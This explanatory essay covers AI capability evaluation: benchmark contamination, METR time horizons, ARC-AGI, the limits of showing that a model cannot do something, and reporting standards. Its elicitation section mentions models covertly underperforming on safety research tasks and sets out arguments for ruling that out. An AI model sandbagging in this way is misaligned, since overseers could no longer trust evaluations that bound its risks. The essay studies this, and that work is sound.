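The worst models still scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size, while the leading models showed little or no drop. With sets this large and scores near 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 3 points, so the larger drops need another explanation. In general,

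gap = effect of exposure + difference in difficulty + chance

*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that GSM1k might be harder than GSM8K in some way that its creators didn't control for, or that models might have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorizing its problems. One check is to test models that can't have seen GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues found hardly any gap between scores on the two sets for two models that predate GSM8K, though models that old solve few such problems. They also found that models with larger gaps tended to assign a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text (r² = 0.36), which suggests partial memorization.

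*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found similar evidence in four newer small models. A contamination test flagged between 21% and 78% of the GSM8K samples. When the researchers redefined the arithmetic operators but kept the wording and numbers of the problems, the test flagged none.

Contaminated models could still do math. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved over half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. It seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for just that model, so Zhang and colleagues think strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have also seen the test.

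In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from generated variants. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, made 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on all 5,000. Most models did worse on these than on the originals, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. They also added an irrelevant detail to some problems. In one, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total.

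| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Their results with irrelevant details are the better evidence for this, but a pupil who expects every number in an exam question to matter might make the same mistake.

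The drop from new names and numbers alone is much less certain. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, taking into account that the 50 versions of each problem are not independent. They found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of those cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their drops are not significant under some other statistical assumptions.

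Later models have mostly withstood superficial changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) ran four models from 2024 and 2025 on 4,473 tests made from 100 problems. The stronger models coped well with rewording, typos and odd formatting. All four did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, and they usually calculated an answer even when a problem rested on an impossible premise. Some small models still seem to be contaminated. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that one family of open models scored 2 to 7% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

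### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, a November 2026 test by Kelly and colleagues, has 136 question families, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but only 86% when they had to get a whole family right on four attempts per question.

This drop differs from the one on GSM1k. The original questions were new too, and 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished writing them. The originals and the variants were about equally difficult for the models, so the results show no sign that the models had memorized the originals.

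The drop also doesn't seem to come from missing skills. A model that lacked a skill would tend to fail a whole family, but among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had only one question that caused trouble. Gemini 4 Carbon answered a typical question correctly on all four attempts 93.8% of the time. If its failures on questions in the same family were unrelated, it would pass 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of the families. It actually passed 80.5%. Most of the drop therefore comes from small, scattered error rates adding up over 16 answers.

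People would probably show a drop as well. They answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Someone with that accuracy and independent errors would get four questions in a row right only 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or ask them to repeat questions, so the 86% doesn't show that models are less consistent than people.

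The model still sometimes relies on pattern-matching. In 8% of the wrong answers, it solved a familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. The questions were selected to trip models up, so this figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

### METR's public and private tasks

We would expect a model that had trained on the public part of a test to do suspiciously well on that part. In March 2026, METR recalculated its time horizons without the public tasks, which made up about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, and some went up, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

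Nearly all of that fall came from RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks. On four of its five tasks, success rates rose from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% with the previous model, Opus 4.5, to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% with Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. RE-Bench tasks are optimization tasks, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other tasks of this kind. METR considers the high scores legitimate and suspects that the fall mostly shows how much a few tasks can change a time horizon estimate. The lower figure is still well within the original error bar.

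The comparison would be better evidence about contamination if METR had chosen the public tasks at random. But all five RE-Bench tasks are public, so removing the public tasks also removes a whole kind of work, including some of the longest tasks in the suite. A model that is good at that work will score lower without those tasks, even if it never saw them in training. To isolate the effect of exposure, METR would need private tasks that match the public ones in kind and length, as GSM1k was meant to match GSM8K.

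Humanity's First Exam could have the same problem. Kelly and colleagues chose its public questions partly for how well they separate strong models from weak ones, so a model's public and private scores could differ even without a leak.

A small gap between the public and private scores doesn't rule out special preparation either, because a developer who trains on tasks that resemble the whole suite will raise both.

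### How to game the METR plot

*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from late 2025, argues that a developer can raise its model's time horizon without having the test questions. That year, the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and only 14 tasks in METR's suite fell in that range. A public paper describes the tasks' topics, and most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, so a developer could commission similar tasks and train on them. Solving one more of the 14 tasks raises the success rate in that range by about 7 percentage points.

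The post does not accuse any company of doing this deliberately. It argues that companies already train heavily on these topics for commercial reasons, so METR's chart measures the work they focus on most. It gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours and none of the six between two and four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the post's guess is that Anthropic had avoided training on them for safety reasons. If so, the model's horizon depended partly on Anthropic's policy about cybersecurity training.

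The post also claimed that METR's choice of curve almost guaranteed an exponential trend. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that other curves give the same trend. The employee thought the trend appears because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. The post's author largely accepted this but still thought the overlap between METR's topics and companies' priorities was a serious problem.

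The people from METR who replied did not really dispute that part. One of the researchers behind the original paper disagreed with some of the post's claims, but placed the limited number and range of tasks near the top of a list of reasons why people overrate or misread time horizons. Another commenter noted that exponential progress also appears in other datasets, but this is useful evidence only if developers weren't training for those datasets too.

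METR has since added tasks, so the figure of 14 is out of date. The argument still applies to any suite with known topics, even if the questions are secret.

### Chollet's argument and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet made a more general version of this argument in 2019, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a particular task. Skill alone is therefore weak evidence of how general a system is. Chollet proposed judging a system by how efficiently it gains new skills, given its built-in knowledge and how much experience it had. On this view, a task counts as new only if the system has not encountered it and its developer did not anticipate it.

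Suppose two models score 80% on payroll tasks, one after training on a million of them and the other after training on none. An employer has no reason to prefer either model for payroll, but the second model's score is much better evidence that it could handle other unfamiliar jobs.

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to require only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognizing objects, so that differences in background would matter less. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the puzzles harder for AI, and each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25%.

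ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The agent is told neither the rules nor the goal and has to work out both by playing. The score compares how many actions the agent needs with how many a person needs on a first try, and 100% means matching or beating the person on every level. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model at launch scored 0.51% on the semi-private games and that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% by July. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder.

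Part of the early difficulty came from the scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all users, but ruled out scaffolds made for the test. The choice of scaffold still mattered in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

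By late November the leading models had nearly perfect scores on all three versions. These are from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

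The last two rows are a good argument for testing on new families. The five models have similar scores on ARC-AGI-1, but their scores on the games span more than 90 points.

The perfect scores are harder to interpret by Chollet's standard. The models had to learn the rules of games they had never seen, which is a real achievement that recalling stored answers could not produce. But developers had known the format for eight months and had 25 public games to study. The March scores came before any such preparation, but they also reflect scaffolds that discarded the models' own reasoning. Neither set of scores is a clean measure of how the models handle something wholly new. The next unfamiliar kind of test could provide one if evaluators fix problems with the scaffold before publishing the test.

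### Is broad training a fair route to broad ability?

Many people would say that Chollet's standard is too strict. Accountants spend years practicing the kinds of problems they will meet at work, and few people think this makes their competence less real. Similarly, a model trained on every kind of bookkeeping can do bookkeeping. Practice on enough different tasks may also teach methods that carry over to new ones, which would fit what Zhang and colleagues found with Mistral Large.

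Training a model on a narrow set of problems is less promising. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems from 50 templates, each with one more condition than the usual GSM-Symbolic problem. The model improved slightly on other templates with one extra condition but got worse on problems with two. Without this training, the far stronger o1-preview solved 94% of the problems with two extra conditions.

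The objection to Chollet seems right for claims about a known domain, if the training covered the domain as broadly as the claim does. Suppose bookkeeping has 100 equally important topics, the test covers 14 of them, and a model starts at 50% on every topic. If the developer trains it only on the 14 tested topics and raises its score on each to 90%, the test score is 90%, but the true average is 0.14 × 90% + 0.86 × 50%, or about 56%. If the developer instead trains it on all 100 topics and raises its score on each to 80%, the test score and the true average are both 80%. The second model is much better at bookkeeping, although its test score is 10 points lower.

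An evaluator could tell the two models apart by testing them on a few unannounced topics from the other 86. That would be enough for a company that wants its books done, but it would not satisfy Chollet, because the second model's developer prepared for those topics as well. To support a claim that a model could take up work nobody has trained it for, such as a job that doesn't exist yet, the evaluator would need tasks from outside bookkeeping.

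## Showing that a model cannot do something

If a model closes a company's accounts correctly once, without cheating or copying a stored answer, it can sometimes close accounts. Showing that a model cannot do this is much harder, because the claim covers every set of accounts and every feasible way of getting the model to do the work. A single success with an untried prompt would refute it.

Safety decisions often depend on claims that a model cannot do something. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR employee, explains that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind justify releasing a model partly by pointing to an upper limit on its risks. One capability they watch for is the ability to fully automate AI research, which could make models improve faster than people can check them.

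### What zero successes can rule out

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Seeing no successes in 128 attempts therefore puts an upper limit of about 2.3% on the success rate, which may still be too high to be reassuring. If the true rate were 2.3%, someone who could make 100 attempts and recognize a success would have a 90% chance of getting one. To show that this chance is below 5%, the evaluator would need to see about 5,800 failures in a row.

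The limit also depends on how the 128 attempts were spread across tasks. If they were all at one task, the limit applies to that task. If the model tried 128 different tasks once each, the limit applies only to the average success rate over the domain, and the model might still solve 1 in 50 of the domain's tasks every time it tries them. If those tasks came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a family, they give only about as much information as 23 independent tasks, and the limit rises to about 13%.

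More importantly, the formula assumes that future attempts will be like the ones in the test. A model that can't open the accounting file will fail 128 times out of 128, but a small fix to the scaffold might raise its success rate to 90%. The evaluator could not have predicted this from failures with the old scaffold, however many there were.

A model can also have a good deal of ability and still record zero successes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵) and has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model will solve the problem 17% of the time.

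Wang and colleagues tested this on open models with made-up algebraic systems. They trained the models only on single operations and then gave them problems with two to five operations. The success rate on a problem closely followed the product of the success rates for its steps, and on some problems it rose from below the 2.3% limit to above 12.5%. Kim and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning hardly helped with questions a model had never solved. The two results are probably compatible, because Wang and colleagues rewarded the models for the steps instead of the whole problem.

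Sometimes even training is unnecessary. If the model with a 30% chance of completing each step gets three tries per step, and can tell when one has worked, it will finish the problem 12% of the time.

### Choosing tasks whose failure is informative

An evaluator usually can't test the outcome itself because doing so would be dangerous or take too long. Redwood Research's 2025 essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the usual procedure. The evaluator chooses a measure of risk, builds a proxy task that resembles the real one or contains easier parts of it, gets the best performance they can from the model on the proxy, and extrapolates to the real task.

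An evaluator might want to show that a model can't build a billing system for a water company and run it for six months without human help. Running 128 six-month trials is impractical, so the evaluator looks for a smaller task that the model would need to be able to do in order to complete the full one.

One option is to test a step that every route to the outcome requires. However the model gets its billing system, it has to move the customers' old records into it without losing any. The project can't succeed more often than this step does, so if the model fails at the step in all 128 attempts, the 2.3% limit on its success rate also applies to the whole project, at least for the methods tried.

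Evaluators can easily be wrong about which steps are necessary, because people tend to list the steps they would need themselves, and a model may be able to skip some of them. For example, an evaluator might show that a model can't remember in month five why the client rejected a design in month one, but the model wouldn't need to remember this if it kept notes in a file.

Evaluators can also test the model on an easier stand-in, such as a two-week version of the project with ten customers and clear instructions. If any model that could do the full project could also do the small one, then a model that fails the small one would fail the full one too. The stand-in has to be easier for the model in every respect. Making it shorter is not enough, since agents on the Remote Labor Index did no worse on projects that take people longer. A test might also remove things the real project allows, such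 as searching the internet or asking the client a question, and the model might fail only because of that.

A model that succeeds at a stand-in may still be unable to do the real project, but the evaluator needs a harder stand-in to show that. Eventually the stand-ins become almost as long and expensive as the project.

Some outcomes can be reached by several routes that share no useful step. To get the software, the model could write it from scratch, adapt an open-source package, or connect several commercial services. To claim that the model can't get it, the evaluator has to show that the model fails on every route. With four routes and no successes in 128 attempts at each, the upper limits on the four success rates add up to about 9%, or 13% if the evaluator wants 95% confidence in all four limits at once. This total covers only the routes the evaluator has listed.

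### How much elicitation is enough

An evaluator can always imagine one more prompt or scaffold, so a claim that a model cannot do something has to specify whose efforts it covers. Redwood Research suggests using a test team at least as capable as the people the developer is worried about. A hundred full-time contractors could reasonably stand in for a few malicious individuals working alone, but not for all the world's AI researchers, who will keep inventing better methods after the test ends. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond to the results. This doesn't work once people can download the model.

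A score that is still rising suggests too little elicitation. If a team gets 10% in the first week, 22% in the second and 31% in the third, then 31% is not the model's limit. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit, though the team may have run out of ideas. Imperfect elicitation is less of a worry when the score is far below the threshold at which a developer would act. If that threshold is 50%, the worry is much smaller at a score of 5% than at 45%.

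A model may also score low because it is unwilling rather than unable to do the task, as OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) illustrates. Redwood Research gives two arguments an evaluator could use to show that a model is not performing far below its ability.

The argument for prompting starts with a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow requests without refusing. It makes three assumptions:

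1. The evaluator has listed all the plausible ways in which the model might underperform. For example, it might avoid tasks that sound harmful, or imitate how a person would do a task when it could do better another way.
2. Helpful-only training has removed most of these habits. This is plausible for habits that also appear during that training, where the developer can correct them.
3. The habits that training missed are unlikely. The evaluator might point out that the model's scores fit the trend from earlier models, and that it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

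The assumption that the list is complete is probably the weakest. The trend is also poor evidence for capabilities that tend to improve in jumps. Evaluators can add other checks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

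The argument for fine-tuning has the evaluator train the model on some tasks of the relevant kind and test it on others. It has different assumptions:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks. With ten tasks split into two groups of five, a problem could easily be confined to one test task. Making the two groups more alike reduces this risk, but the training may then teach the model a skill it didn't have, and the limit will be too high for the model as released.
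2. The training rewards better work. If graders can't distinguish an excellent system design from a decent one, they can't reward the difference. Copying human demonstrations can even make a model worse. AI agents on RE-Bench ran the scoring program about eight times as often as people did, so training them to work like people might remove a strategy that suits them.
3. The training succeeds in changing the model. It may need more examples than the evaluator has.

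Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Both arguments seem much stronger for short tasks that a program can check than for the billing project. An evaluator could fine-tune a model on thousands of record transfers, but would struggle to find even 50 six-month projects to train it on, or graders who could reliably rank the results. Unfortunately, current models already do well on most of the short, checkable tasks.

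### METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5

Tests alone used to be enough to set a useful upper limit on what a model could do. METR estimated that the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was between 75 and 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. Even the upper end, just under six hours, was far shorter than a project lasting weeks.

Showing that a model cannot do something had become much harder by early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 passed too many of METR's tasks for a precise estimate of its abilities. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, it also got the maximum score on the tests Anthropic had used to place earlier models below ASL-4, a safety level in the company's policy. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher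 there, and they said no. The researchers know the work well, but their employer wanted to release the model.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate, open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR concluded that these tasks could not provide an upper limit and that it would need to develop more hard tasks.

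METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Besides the failures it had seen, METR relied on the trend in capabilities, what it knew about earlier models, and a small amount of information from Anthropic, which suggested that Mythos 5 had improved roughly as much as expected. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than a limit found through tests, because it assumes that the next model won't depart from the trend. METR said that a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information.

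Writing harder tasks would help, but it is expensive. The METR employee calculated that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. A new suite may also become too easy before it is finished. The post predicted that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could be used to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. This was nearly true of METR's software tasks by June 2026, and in November Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure.

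### From test scores to evidence inside the company

METR's later assessments rely more on information from the developer. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee, and background trends, with its own tests as a supplement.

METR (2026) took a similar approach to Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but looser safeguards. It found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. This finding was based mostly on a constrained speed competition in AI research, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

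The summary was published in November but describes METR's views on 23 September. It refers readers to METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had much more access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks studying data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

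This kind of evidence has an advantage over a benchmark because Anthropic's staff use the models on actual research with the best methods they can find. If a model could do all the research by itself, we would expect a much larger acceleration than a doubling. But the effect of a new model takes time to appear, so the data may reveal little about what the newest one can do. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

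People with similar evidence can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached one of its thresholds for autonomous AI, citing METR's estimate of the acceleration. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on a separate threshold for biology, but asks what higher result would have changed it. This is a fair question about any claim that a model cannot do something, because if no realistic result would have led the company to give up the claim, the tests did little to support it.

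## What a report of a capability must state

Unless a company says beforehand which results would change its mind, readers can't tell whether any would have. They also can't tell from a score of 82% alone whether the model had one attempt or a hundred, or whether the tasks were new to it or had been on the internet for years. The evaluator usually knows these things, so the evaluator has to report them.

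### What a reader needs to check

Each item below lets a reader check part of the inference from the test results to the claim.

| What the evaluator should state | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| The claim and its domain | Whether the tasks cover what the claim covers |
| Where the tasks came from, and which ones the evaluator dropped | Whether the sample leans towards easy or convenient tasks |
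| The task families and their sizes | How much independent evidence there is |
| Some example tasks with answers | What the work is like and how hard it is |
| The tools, scaffold, budget and number of attempts | Whether a user would have the same help |
| The effort spent on elicitation | Whether a low score could be due to a poor setup |
| The scoring method, and who read the transcripts | Whether the successes are real |
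| Any overlap with the training data | Whether the model could have seen the answers |
| The margin of error | Whether a difference could be chance |
| How people did on the same tasks | What the score means in human terms |
| What nobody tested | Where the claim stops |

How much each item matters depends on the claim. Elicitation effort, for example, matters much more for a claim that a model can't do something than for a claim that it can.

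Carro and colleagues divide evaluations into parts that largely match this list. They also warn against confusing the criterion (what makes an answer good) with the metric (the number that represents it). In a coding test, the criterion might be that the model fixed the bug, and the metric might be the share of solutions that pass automated tests. If an evaluator reports only the metric, readers can't judge whether the metric was a good choice.

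### Rewriting an inflated claim

Suppose a company announces that "the model scores 82% on our coding suite and is an expert programmer." The suite consists of 300 bugs, five from each of 60 open-source Python projects. The evaluator started with 360 bugs and dropped 60 that needed a database or another outside service. The model had three attempts at each bug, and the evaluator counted the bug as fixed if any attempt passed the project's automated tests.

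Three corrections lower the score considerably:

| Successes counted | Score |
|---|---|
| Any of three attempts passes the tests | 82% |
| The first attempt passes the tests | 66% |
| The same, only for bugs whose fixes came out after the training cutoff | 57% |
| The same, without fixes that a programmer rejected | 51% |

The evaluator should use first attempts because somebody with a new bug may not be able to tell which of three fixes works.

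The training cutoff matters because the projects had already published fixes for 200 of the bugs by then. On its first attempt, the model fixed 141 of those 200 bugs and 57 of the 100 newer ones. The older bugs may have been easier, but the newer ones are still safer evidence of how the model would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

A programmer then read all 57 successful fixes and found that six worked only for the inputs in the tests, which leaves 51 out of 100.

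The score also needs a margin of error. The 100 newer bugs come from 20 projects. If the correlation between results within a project is 0.3, they give about as much information as 45 independent bugs, so the margin is about 15 points.

Calling the model an "expert" requires a comparison with people. Suppose ten professional developers who were new to the projects tried the same 100 bugs, with up to two hours for each, and fixed 58 by the same standard. The seven-point gap between them and the model could easily be chance, so the model may be about as good as these developers at this kind of work. The comparison doesn't show how the model would do against an expert who knows the code. "Programmer" is also too broad, because programmers design software, add features and review other people's work, and the suite tested none of these.

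A claim that the evidence could support is:

> Version 3.1 of the model correctly fixed 51 of 100 bugs from 20 open-source Python projects on its first attempt, with a margin of error of 15 points. It worked alone in our standard scaffold with a budget of $5 per bug. The projects published their own fixes after the model's training cutoff, and a programmer checked every fix that passed the tests. Developers new to the projects fixed 58 of the same bugs. We excluded bugs that needed a database or other outside service, and did not test other languages, software design or new features.

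The statement includes the version number, scaffold and budget because the result might not hold for a different system. The 82% can stay in the full report if the evaluator labels it as the share of all 300 bugs that the model fixed in at least one of three attempts. That figure is useful to anyone who has a good way of checking fixes. The full report should also describe the elicitation, for example that the evaluator spent two days adjusting the prompt using bugs from other projects.

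Most of these corrections would take the company almost no extra work, because its evaluator already had the information. Only the human comparison and the review of the 57 fixes would take much.

### Existing standards

Several groups have drawn up standards for evaluations or for reporting them. Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card is a short list of questions for any AI evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much longer list for developers' reports on whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, the agency's draft guidance for testing language models and agents on benchmarks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains requirements for evaluations.

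| Standard | On tasks | On methods | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Card | What a higher score means, and whether the tasks have a structure, such as shared skills | Which conditions the evaluator varied and which stayed fixed | Proposal in a 2026 conference paper, not binding |
| STREAM | Number of items, how the evaluator chose any subset, and an example with its answer | Model version, safeguards, prompts, tools, scaffold and budget | Proposal from August 2025, not binding |
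| NIST AI 800-2 | Clear objectives, and benchmarks that fit them | How to run the tests, then analyze and report the results | Draft from January 2026, voluntary |
| EU code | Results that carry over to real conditions | Sound tests that others can reproduce | Voluntary to sign, but linked to a binding law |

The Evaluation Card is the best of these for explaining what a score means. It also includes a check, where feasible, of whether the evaluator's conclusions would hold under a different theory of capability. In their own experiment, Jo and Wilson varied the wording of the questions but kept the sampling settings fixed, took only one answer per prompt, and used no extended reasoning. Stating these conditions takes two sentences and prevents much misreading. However, the card has no entry for where the tasks came from or how well people performed on them, so a completed card can still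 lack much of what a reader needs.

STREAM is far more specific, with 28 criteria in six groups, most of which have a minimum level and a level for full credit. For the example task, the minimum is one item with a sample answer, and full credit requires the evaluator to explain whether the item is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of the methods, and full credit requires details such as the sampling settings and the limits on time or tokens. McCaslin and colleagues also ask which scores would show that a model has or lacks the dangerous capability, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test. Developers must put all of this in one document, so they can't get credit for human results that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

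STREAM's 28-question checklist omits two important topics, contamination and whether the test items come in families. The standard also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, although much of it would suit other subjects. McCaslin and colleagues stress that it measures the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

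NIST took comments on the January draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes with ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its July guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), still cites the January draft and builds on it. *Best Practice* partly fills both of STREAM's gaps, because it asks evaluators to consider contamination and warns that similar test items can share quirks that affect the results.

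The International Network also says that evaluators comparing models should always score the answers in the same way but don't always need to give every model the same prompt. If the claim is about the best a model can do, a prompt that confuses the model is a poor test, even if it suits another model. Evaluators who adjust a prompt should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance excludes tests of agents and the interpretation of results, so it offers little help in deciding what claim a score supports.

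According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the EU code's chapter on safety and security requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result has the cause the evaluator claims, rather than, for example, a bug in the scoring program. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. These principles are good, but they are much less specific than STREAM. Evaluators could meet them in many ways, and two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a coding suite has external validity.

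Companies choose whether to sign the code, which is meant to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, and Carro and colleagues describe the EU as the first to make evaluations of general-purpose AI mandatory.

In July 2026, NIST published a draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which covers how to document AI for the public. In November, it released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) for comment, which covers how to measure how much AI helps people do things.

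### What developers and leaderboards leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, which left 23 to compare. For eight of these, at least one report earned full credit on some evaluation, and for another eight, the best score was partial credit. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what result would have led to a different conclusion.

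Individual evaluations met fewer criteria than this suggests, because the three companies reported different things. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. The best figures were 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

Some of the missing details would have changed how readers understood the results. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, so o3 appeared to be no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators later recommended a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement.

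Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher on three of the six tests, and the gap on the other three was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. For a reader worried about biological weapons, knowing that the model does about as well as experts is much more important than knowing that it does better than the last Gemini.

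All three researchers also helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. They tried to limit the effect of their judgment by having two people assess most of the evaluations independently and by inviting the companies to comment. The criteria had not been published when the companies wrote their reports, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing some. But the three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical report in 2025 was probably worse. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports are becoming more detailed, and their figures should not be taken to describe reports from late 2026.

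In *Evaluation Cards*, whose cards are unrelated to Jo and Wilson's, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger sample in much less depth. They combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked for a few basic settings needed to repeat each test: the sampling temperature (which controls randomness), the maximum answer length and, for agents, the evaluation's plan and limits. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the plan and limits were missing for every agent evaluation.

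Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the outsiders' entries for these pairs included 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' included none.

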